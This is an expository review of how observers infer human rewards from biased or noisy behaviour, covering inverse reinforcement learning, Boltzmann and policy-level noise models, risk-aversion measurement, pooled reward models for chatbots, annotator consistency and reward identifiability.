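| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Apply the Boltzmann rule | Random slips |
| Chances of each outcome | Raise them to a power n above 1 and rescale | Illusion of control |
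| Chances of each outcome | Multiply them by exp(ω × value) and rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and give losses a different weight | Loss aversion |
| Adding reward and future value | Follow the peak reward instead of the sum | Attention to the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Lower γ, plan only h steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

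The commuter at the drawbridge shows how one of these changes works. The bridge route is worth −2 if the bridge is down and −5 if it is up, with equal chances, and the back road is worth −3. An optimist with ω = 1 multiplies the two chances by exp(−2) and exp(−5), which after rescaling gives a 95% chance that the bridge is down. The bridge route then seems worth −2.1, so the optimist takes it every day and loses an average of half a point per trip compared with the back road. An observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that the commuter likes the bridge.

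Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias and measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward after watching them. They used simulations because checking an inferred reward against a real person's true reward requires first making assumptions about that person's biases.

### When a known bias reveals more than perfect choice

If the observer knows exactly which bias a person has, the person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than perfect behaviour would. A perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. In one of the simulated grids, a large reward lies beyond a hole in the ice and a small one lies nearby. A perfect planner goes around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five moves ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can tell which value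 it has.

The same thing happened with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The observer considered four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A more short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front.

| Steps planned ahead | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
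|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. With four equally likely rewards, an observer who still gives the true one a probability of 25% has learned nothing. A low log loss is not evidence that the short-sighted driver drives well.

Chan and colleagues also generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. With 30 observed steps, the observer learned more from every bias except loss aversion, at some strength, than from perfect choice. Strong optimism was the most informative. This comparison uses the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse.

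They prove that the difference between what an observer can learn from a perfect chooser and from a Boltzmann chooser can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth a positive but unknown amount and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first, so the observer learns nothing about the amount. A Boltzmann chooser sometimes takes the second by mistake, and an observer who already knows β can infer the amount from how often this happens. The mistakes of the less reliable teachers in the simulation by Barnett and colleagues are informative in the same way.

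*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) presents a related result for groups of demonstrators, showing that adding imperfect experts can greatly reduce the number of rewards compatible with the observed behavior.

### When the observer assumes random slips instead

The observer in these simulations knew the bias, an advantage that real observers lack. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an observer who assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This wrong assumption worsened the observer's inferences by much more than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another.

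In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer who ignores it gives the true one a probability of 1 in 64. An observer who treats a bias as a preference can give it a much lower probability, just as the observer of the commuter went from even odds to 3,000 to 1 against the truth. On the icy grid, a short-sighted person walks to the nearby reward because the distant one is beyond their planning horizon, and the Boltzmann observer infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

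Part of the damage probably comes from assuming a high β. Fitting β to the biased people, as Ghosal and colleagues did, would probably have reduced the damage.

An inexact model of the bias can still help. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did an observer who mistook someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead for someone with a low γ, or the reverse. But the observer still had to know that the person was short-sighted. Learning an unknown bias from data is harder, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports mixed results.

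### Noise over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with repeated errors without identifying the bias behind them. They apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total discounted reward it earns on average. In effect, the person draws one policy at random, with better policies more likely, and then keeps to it. They may do so because of a bias, muscle memory or a lack of time to think.

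In the trajectory and causal versions of the Boltzmann model, once the reward is known, the probability of an action depends only on the current state. After seeing a person take route A four mornings in a row, an observer still gives A a 12% chance on the fifth. If the person is instead following one policy, each action is evidence about which policy it is, and so helps the observer predict what they will do next.

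Suppose the commuter's policy is a fixed probability of taking A, and the observer scores each policy by its average daily reward, again with β = 2. The observer must also weight each policy before considering its reward. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use weights that favour policies that almost always or almost never take a given action. With these weights, the predicted chance of A is 20% on the first morning, 71% after one morning on A and 93% after four.

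With many states, there are far too many policies to list, and the probabilities of actions in different states depend on one another. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution in three steps:

1. They build a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns the probability of each action. The list stays the same throughout a game, so each list defines one policy.
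2. They train the network to produce policies that earn a high reward but differ from one another. Variety is hard to measure directly, so a second network estimates it by learning to tell these policies from ones drawn using the starting weights alone.
3. They sample 50,000 policies, play a game with each, and train a sequence model on the results to predict the next action from everything that has happened so far.

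These steps need the reward and a simulator of the task but no human data.

### Predicting people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Each game lasted about three minutes. In each of three kitchen layouts, the models had to predict each action from the game so far.

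The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained by behaviour cloning on other people's games in the same kitchens, although it started each game with no data on human play. When a player repeatedly made the same poor move in the same situation, the policy version learned to predict it, while the ordinary model kept predicting a different move.

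These scores can be misleading because the players did nothing in most of the recorded steps, and a model can score well just by predicting that. This is why a version of the method with no information about the reward seemed to rival the full one. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the idle steps, that version did poorly and the ordinary Boltzmann model did better than before. The policy version and the cloned model still beat the Boltzmann model, though the policy version picked the exact action slightly less often than the cloned model.

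They also trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a human player. Partners trained with the policy version did better in all three kitchens than partners trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model, but the human player in this test was a program that copied human games. Giving the partner a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method's main advantage is that it can adapt to those actions.

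### From predicting habits to inferring rewards

The players' goal in Overcooked was known in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover an unknown reward. They expect their more accurate model to do better, but left this to future work. Better prediction may not be enough to recover the reward, as the example of the smoker shows.

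In the commuter example, the policy version removes most of the false confidence. After four mornings on A, the odds favour the wrong reward by about 6 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1, and more mornings on A can't raise them above 7.4 to 1. The observer still favours the wrong reward, but other evidence could easily correct the mistake.

That limit depends on scoring policies by their average day, but Laidlaw and Dragan's formula uses the total. If the total covers four days, the commuter loses 4 instead of 1 by always taking A, and the limit rises to e⁸, the same 3,000 to 1 as before. Anyone using the method to infer rewards must therefore decide how β should change with task length.

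An older method infers rewards in this general way. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) calls the Boltzmann form awkward and hard to justify, and instead starts with a belief about how much reward the person's policy as a whole is likely to lose. The method estimates the policy from the behaviour, then works out how much that policy would lose under each candidate reward, and favours rewards under which the loss is plausible. Suppose the observer believes that the chance of losing more than x is exp(−2x), and that always taking A loses 1 under the true reward and nothing under the rival. Once the habit is clear, the odds stay at about 14 to 1 in favour of the rival, however long the record grows. The method was tested only on simulated demonstrators whose errors were random, so the tests don't show how it handles habits.

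Later work has not yet filled the gap. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, planned to compare the policy distribution with the ordinary model and with one whose β varies from state to state, but did not run the experiments. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help simulated people build structures from blocks. The assistants did best when trained with models of people that combine planning with imitation of human play, and worst when trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models. This result supports the case against the ordinary model, but the study measured how much the assistants helped, not whether anyone recovered the right reward.

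*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, like Laidlaw and Dragan, also assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. A commuter who takes route A for a month, then discovers that route B is open again and takes B from then on, has corrected a mistake. A model with a fixed policy represents the same record as random switching between the two routes.

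## Noise mistaken for preference, and disagreement mistaken for noise

An observer can mistake random errors for a preference when the available answers leave more room for error on one side than on the other. Economists encountered this problem when measuring risk aversion, a preference for more certain winnings over winnings that are higher on average.

A standard test of risk aversion is a list of ten choices, each between a safe bet and a risky one. The risky bet gets better from row to row while the safe one stays the same. Someone who never errs picks the safe bet in the first n rows and the risky bet after that, and a higher n means more risk aversion. Many researchers simply count the safe choices.

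Suppose a person answers a share e of the rows at random. They pick the safe bet in half of those rows, so the expected number of safe choices is

(1 − e)n + 5e

On a list of 10 choices between a safe and a risky option, suppose a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, should choose the safe option 4 times. If they answer 30% of the rows at random, they make 4.3 safe choices on average and look slightly risk-averse. Someone who prefers the safe option in 7 rows but answers at random equally often averages 6.4, and looks less risk-averse than they are. Random answers move average scores towards 5, and a larger sample doesn't remove this bias.

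### A correlation that changes sign

Several studies had found that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, asked whether these people dislike risk or just make more mistakes. The answer matters for policy because people with lower cognitive ability are also less likely to own shares. If they stay out of the stock market because they dislike risk, there is little reason to persuade them to invest, but if they stay out by mistake, clearer products or financial education might help.

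The study used two lists of choices between a safe and a risky 50:50 bet, with prizes in Danish crowns. In the early list, the safe bet pays 30 or 50 and the risky one pays 5 or an amount that rises from 60 to 220. In the late list, the safe bet pays 25 or 45 and the risky one pays 5 or an amount that rises from 40 to 215. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky bet after 2 safe choices in the early list and after 5 in the late one.

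Economists often write the utility of an amount x as x^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ measures risk aversion and is 0 for a risk-neutral person. Andersson and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.25 for their participants as a group. Two people with exactly that taste would get these average scores:

| | Safe choices, early list | Safe choices, late list |
|---|---|---|
| Never answers at random | 3 | 6 |
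| Answers 30% of rows at random | 3.6 | 5.7 |

The careless person looks more risk-averse than the careful one in the early list and less so in the late list.

Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the early list, and 1,396 returned for the late list in 2009. One row, picked at random, paid out real money. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 pattern puzzles, and the number they solved was the measure of cognitive ability.

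After the researchers dropped people who gave the same answer in every row, the correlation between ability and safe choices was −0.073 in the early list and +0.114 in the late one. Both correlations are statistically significant, and the sign also flipped among the 905 people who remained in both samples. If ability were correlated with a taste for risk, its correlation with safe choices should have had the same sign in both lists.

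The correlations are small. A person one standard deviation higher in ability made about 0.14 fewer safe choices in the early list and 0.14 to 0.2 more in the late one. But the relationship reported in earlier studies was also modest, and Andersson and colleagues argue that the choice of list could have produced it. They cite a 2010 study by Sousa that used six lists, three skewed in each direction, and found no relationship.

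They then fitted a model of noisy choice to both lists together. When the model gave everyone the same amount of noise, more able people appeared slightly less risk-averse, though only at the 10% significance level. When noise could vary with ability, that relationship was no longer significant, and noise fell clearly as ability rose. Older people, by contrast, answered more noisily, and allowing for this revealed that they were less risk-averse than younger people. The links between personality and risk aversion hardly changed, so the method does not remove every difference in risk aversion.

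The mistakes may have been systematic rather than random. Some people may tend to switch near the middle of any list, and Andersson and colleagues read the earlier literature as broadly consistent with this habit. It would pull scores towards 5, as random answers do, but someone who always switched in the middle would look perfectly consistent within each list.

### When more caution predicts more gambling

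The fitted model adds noise to the utility of each bet, as the Boltzmann rule does. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this has an awkward consequence. One of their examples is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. Someone who never errs takes the gamble if ρ is below 0.19. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

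| Risk aversion ρ | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Up to ρ = 0.75, more risk-averse people gamble less, as they should. Beyond that, they gamble more. Raising ρ makes the safe option relatively more attractive, but it also flattens the utility curve, which brings all the utilities closer together. The utility of the $5 exceeds that of the gamble by 1.27 at ρ = 0.75, but by only 0.22 at ρ = 5. Because the noise stays the same size, the probability of choosing the gamble moves back towards 50%.

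An observer who sees someone take the gamble 33% of the time therefore can't tell whether ρ is 0.32 or 2. Since β is known here, this ambiguity doesn't come from the trade-off between β and the scale of the reward.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier one eventually starts to rise as risk aversion increases. This holds under the two utility functions that economists use most, and for any noise that is independent and has the same distribution for both options. Larger prizes make the problem worse by moving the turning point down towards the level of risk aversion at which a person is indifferent between the gambles, which is 0.19 in the example. Whatever the choice data, the usual fitting method cannot produce an estimate above the turning point, even for an extremely cautious person.

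Andersson and colleagues had tried to prevent this by dividing each utility difference by the range of utilities in its row. According to Apesteguia and Ballester, this fix fails when a choice involves more than three different prizes, and every row of the Danish lists has four.

### Randomness in the taste itself

The solution that Apesteguia and Ballester recommend is to move the randomness. In a random parameter model, the person draws a value of ρ on each occasion from a distribution around their usual one, and then picks the better bet without error. They take the gamble whenever the value they draw is below 0.19. If the draws follow a logistic distribution, the chance of this is

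1 / (1 + exp(k(ρ − 0.19)))

where k measures how steady the taste is. With k = 2, someone whose usual ρ is 0.32 gambles 44% of the time and someone whose usual ρ is 2 does so 3% of the time. The chance always falls as ρ rises, so with k known each frequency fits only one taste.

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both kinds of model to choices by 253 people from an earlier experiment. The model with noise on utility gave an average risk aversion ρ of 0.66, and the model with noise on the taste gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The participants' true risk aversion is unknown, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts and, also as predicted, is larger for the most risk-averse. The two models gave nearly identical estimates of impatience, 0.27 and 0.26. The same anomaly exists for impatience in principle, but it matters only when payments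 are much further apart in time than in most experiments.

The random parameter model gives a bet zero probability if another bet is better under every possible taste. It therefore cannot explain even one slip, such as taking a bet that pays less in every outcome, just as the observer who assumed perfect choice could not explain a single burger. The model also treats all randomness in choice as changing preference, like that of a canteen customer who wants salad on some days and a burger on others.

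The choice of model did not change the answer to the Danish question. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) combined early and late lists with a random parameter model and again found that cognitive ability is related to noise but not to risk aversion.

### The same split from different populations

The opposite mistake, treating lasting differences between people as noise, is easy to make when researchers pool answers from a crowd. Suppose 70% of the answers favour option A over option B. Everyone might mildly prefer A and pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of the people might always pick A while the other 30% always pick B. In the first case, a system should give everyone A, but in the second, doing so gives 30% of people the wrong option every time.

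Fitting a separate β to each person while assuming shared values would only mark the minority as unreliable. Asking each person the same question twice does help distinguish the two populations. In the population with one mild preference, a person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while in the population with two camps, everyone repeats their answer. Two different people agree 58% of the time in either population, so agreement between people can't distinguish the populations.

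Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general version, that anonymous forced choices show only the overall split, not where the disagreement comes from. Lasting disagreement equals, up to a constant, the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves. This difference is 42% minus 42%, or zero, when everyone shares one mild preference, and 42% minus 0% when there are two camps whose members always choose the same way.

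They also consider people who have no preference but have to choose anyway. If 40% of people always pick A and the rest toss a coin, the split is again 70 to 30, and people give the same answer 70% of the time when asked again. The figures would be the same if half the population picked A 94% of the time and the other half picked it 46% of the time. Repeating the question can't distinguish these two cases, but letting people answer "no preference" can.

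The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying tendency is fixed. Someone who remembers their earlier answer will seem more consistent than they are, and someone who has changed their mind will seem noisier. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions.

### What a pooled reward ranks

Chatbot developers often use the Bradley-Terry formula to train a single reward model on comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a model learns when the answers depend on "hidden context", meaning information missing from the model's input. This can be the identity of the person answering, the criterion they had in mind, or a passing lapse of judgement.

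Their central result is that, if every pair of options is compared equally often, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options. This happens because training stops changing an option's reward when the model's predicted number of wins for that option matches the observed number. Options with more wins therefore end up with higher rewards, regardless of which options they beat.

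This can contradict the majority. Suppose three people in five rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, but the fitted model ranks B above A and predicts that people will choose A over B only 42% of the time. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked A above B. If the majority realised this, they could restore that ranking by claiming to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, which is well known from the study of elections.

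The pooled reward also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In another of their examples, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 per student, but students prefer the answer without it in 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

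Treating disagreement as noise is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, provided the distribution is not too unusual. Thurstone's random impressions satisfy this condition, but grant information does not, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, however many comparisons it has.

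### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each option a range of scores instead of one. One version learns an average and a variance, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. Training still maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, but the model can now account for a contested option by giving it a wide spread of scores.

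They first tested the new method on an artificial problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option above 0.8 is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it has the same Borda count as option 0.4. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The new method correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of possible values.

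The main experiment used a public dataset in which people compared chatbot answers. For half of the comparisons they judged which answer was more helpful, and for the other half which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which question a person was answering. The researchers then used it to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher.

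| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance, scored by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, scored by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
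| Fixed scores, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring cautiously means judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range, so a response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other gets a low score. All of the improvement comes from this caution, since the new models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were judged by their average scores. The new models were also about two points less accurate on helpfulness. The experiment measured which responses the reward models scored higher and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

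The method also detected that something was missing. In the version with an average and a variance, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined. But a wide spread could come from random slips or lasting disagreement, and Saravanan and colleagues later proved that both explanations fit anonymous comparisons equally well. Here the researchers knew the cause because they had combined the two sets of comparisons themselves.

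*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about people's backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining answers. The approach depends on people's views following the recorded groups, so a careful person who disagrees with their own group may look careless.

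### How often people repeat their own answers

Asking the same person twice takes little effort, yet few researchers do it. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators, the people who label the data, agreed with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a 2026 study based partly on interviews with practitioners, found that very few practitioners had measured this consistency and that the field has no agreed rule for how long to wait before asking again.

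Abercrombie and colleagues then ran the test on four labelling tasks. They chose 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and had 16 people label them twice, two weeks apart. The last column below estimates how much of the disagreement between people is lasting. It is the result of the subtraction from Saravanan and colleagues, divided by the disagreement between people.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Lasting share of disagreement |
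|---|---|---|---|
| Is this offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is this positive, negative or neutral? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

On these items, most of the disagreement between people was no greater than the inconsistency in one person's own answers. A researcher who attributed every disagreement over an offensive sentence to a difference in values would have been mostly wrong. The share of disagreement that persisted was highest for whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually regard as an objective question. These shares are rough because the sample was 16 people and the items were chosen for being contested.

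Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to sort individual items. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagreed with each other but each answered consistently, and ambiguous if people also contradicted their own answers. Two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels did not match the pattern of agreement, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

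Other kinds of judgement seem steadier. *Too Categorical to be Human*, a 2025 study of how people appraise emotional situations, split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured how they departed from the consensus in each. These departures correlated at 0.66 between the halves. This method needs no repeated questions, but it also picks up habits such as always using the top of the scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a 2026 study of how alike chatbot answers are, raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when a rater saw the same pair of answers again in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of at most a third of a point on a five-point scale.

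*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small 2026 test of how consistently people compare chatbot answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The Boltzmann rule predicts a difference in this direction, although with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The researchers responded by testing their models only on strong preferences. That gives cleaner data, but it removes the cases where a person's values are closely balanced, which a reward model needs to learn how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

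All such figures depend on how much time passes before people answer the same questions again. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, people did so within the same session, when they may remember their earlier answers. Two of the papers compared different intervals and found that people became less consistent as the interval grew. A longer interval reduces the effect of memory but allows more time for real changes of mind, which the subtraction counts as noise.

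### Consistent answers and inconsistent ones

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that some answers express no preference. In one dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange, in which a chatbot replies to "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

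People who contradicted themselves more rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness and is not symmetric noise.

The ten-row list suggests a simpler explanation, which is carelessness. Random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50. If careful people rate a request at 80, someone who answers at random 30% of the time will average 71 and look permissive even if they aren't. A person who rates everything at 100 will also never contradict themselves. The two explanations predict different ratings for mild requests, the ones other people put well below 50. If carelessness is the cause, inconsistent people should rate these requests as more harmful than others do.

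High consistency can mislead as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language models used as judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. Some of what each model repeats is bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with human annotators, in which one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers when asked again, so the test will record a lasting disagreement between them, even though they may want the same things from a chatbot and have only read the question differently. To find out, a researcher has to ask them what they took the word to mean.

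## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Asking a person the same question twice, or changing the prices on a menu, can rule out some explanations of their choices, but others will fit however much behaviour is observed. How many remain depends on what the observer already knows about the planner. The easiest case is an observer who knows everything about it.

### With a known planner

Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly and the observer knows β, which fixes the scale of the reward. The observer has also watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. For a single choice of lunch, this is enough to determine the rewards except for the zero point of the scale. At β = 1, a customer who orders the salad 73% of the time and the burger otherwise values the salad 1 more than the burger.

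Sequences of decisions leave more open. A choice at a junction reveals only the difference between two Q-values, which combine immediate and later rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this hides in the causal version of the model. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy π and has those numbers as its soft values:

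R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

The behaviour places no restriction on v. Counting shows the same thing. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward is 30 numbers. The policy gives only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one per state. Economists knew of the problem earlier, and Magnac and Thesmar had a version of the result in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

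### Potential shaping

Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a change known as potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state (set to zero where the task ends). Suppose someone can walk to work past a quiet street or through a café, with γ = 0.9, and the café has a potential of 10 while every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the café adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9 at the moment of choosing. The two cancel, so a commuter who likes arriving at the café and dislikes leaving it by these amounts behaves just like one who feels nothing about it.

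*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Q* version of the model leaves exactly the same ambiguity as the causal version. The paper also allows the reward to depend on how chance events turn out, which adds a second source of ambiguity. The commuter at the drawbridge gets −2 if the bridge is down and −5 if it is up, with equal chances, and chooses by the average of −3.5. Swapping the two rewards does not change the average, so the commuter's choices cannot rule out the swapped version.

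Neither ambiguity matters to a robot that stays in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, potential shaping and this reshuffling of chance outcomes.

The ambiguity can cause mistakes when the environment changes. If engineers repair the drawbridge so that it is down 90% of the time, crossing it is truly worth −2.3, which beats the back road at −3. The swapped reward values the crossing at −4.7, so the robot takes the back road. Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of error has no limit, because wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign an action any value.

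That result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, but an observer who attaches rewards only to states and actions can still go wrong through potential shaping. In the café example, the observer might attach the extra 9 to the left turn that leads there. If roadworks then divert the left turn to another street, the inferred reward still includes 9 for turning left, with no later penalty to cancel it.

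Comparisons can remove the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward of every possible step can be determined if people give unlimited answers comparing path fragments of every length, including a single step against no step. If people compare only whole paths from the start, some potential shaping remains undetermined. The proof assumes Boltzmann noise with a known β, because the size of each reward is inferred from how often people contradict themselves.

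### A second environment or a second discount rate

The commuter who feels nothing about the café and the one who is thrilled and then sorry behave alike only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the thrill of 9 still counts for 9, but the regret of 10 a step later counts for only 5. If the routes are otherwise equal and β = 1, the first commuter goes through the café half the time and the second goes 98% of the time. An observer who sees two people with the same reward but different discount factors can therefore tell which of the two rewards they share.

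Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two people share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to them, an observer who knows both policies can determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the two environments are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping: apart from adding a constant, no change to the reward may count as potential shaping in both environments. For perfect choosers, earlier work needed observations from many specially chosen environments, and even then the scale of the reward remained unknown.

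Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the condition with one that a computer can check. When two people differ only in their discount factors, the number of independent changes in next-state probabilities from one action to another must be one less than the number of states. The walk to work has four states (the junction, the café, the street and the office), so it needs three independent changes, but it has only one, because only the junction offers a real choice. Observing a second person with a different discount factor shows whether the commuter prefers the café to the street, but cannot reveal a liking for both, because everyone passes through one or the other.

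Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the test's result, and Cao and colleagues note that environments that barely pass the test will magnify errors in the estimated policies.

Some preferences stay hidden however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment containing something that changes regardless of what people do. A canteen customer may love sunny days, but their orders can't show it because they don't affect the weather. This is harmless as long as the assistant can't change the weather either. But if the hidden preference is about the office temperature, and the assistant controls the heating, the assistant needs to know a preference that the customer never had an opportunity to reveal.

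Restricting the possible rewards also helps. If the reward depends only on the state, one person's behaviour can be enough. Rolland and colleagues found that the environment must then meet the same requirement as for two people who differ only in discount factor. A reward built from a few known features leaves fewer numbers to find. A deadline can help too. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows the value of the final state, the way choices change as the deadline approaches can determine the rest of the reward.

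All of this assumes that the observer knows what the person expects each action to lead to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats those beliefs as a further unknown, and behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, the discount factor and the beliefs together. Researchers sometimes assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. For example, a player who is serving presumably gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and given that reward, the choice of serve is evidence about the player's beliefs.

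Suppose the observer does not assume the Boltzmann rule, but only that the person is learning and that their average loss shrinks towards zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that, in general, even unlimited data then reveal only the person's favourite action in each state, not how they rank the others. Assuming the Boltzmann rule lets the observer learn more, but it requires assuming that the person knows exactly what every action is worth.

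### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption about the planner. Their observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so observing more behaviour would add nothing. The observer's task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

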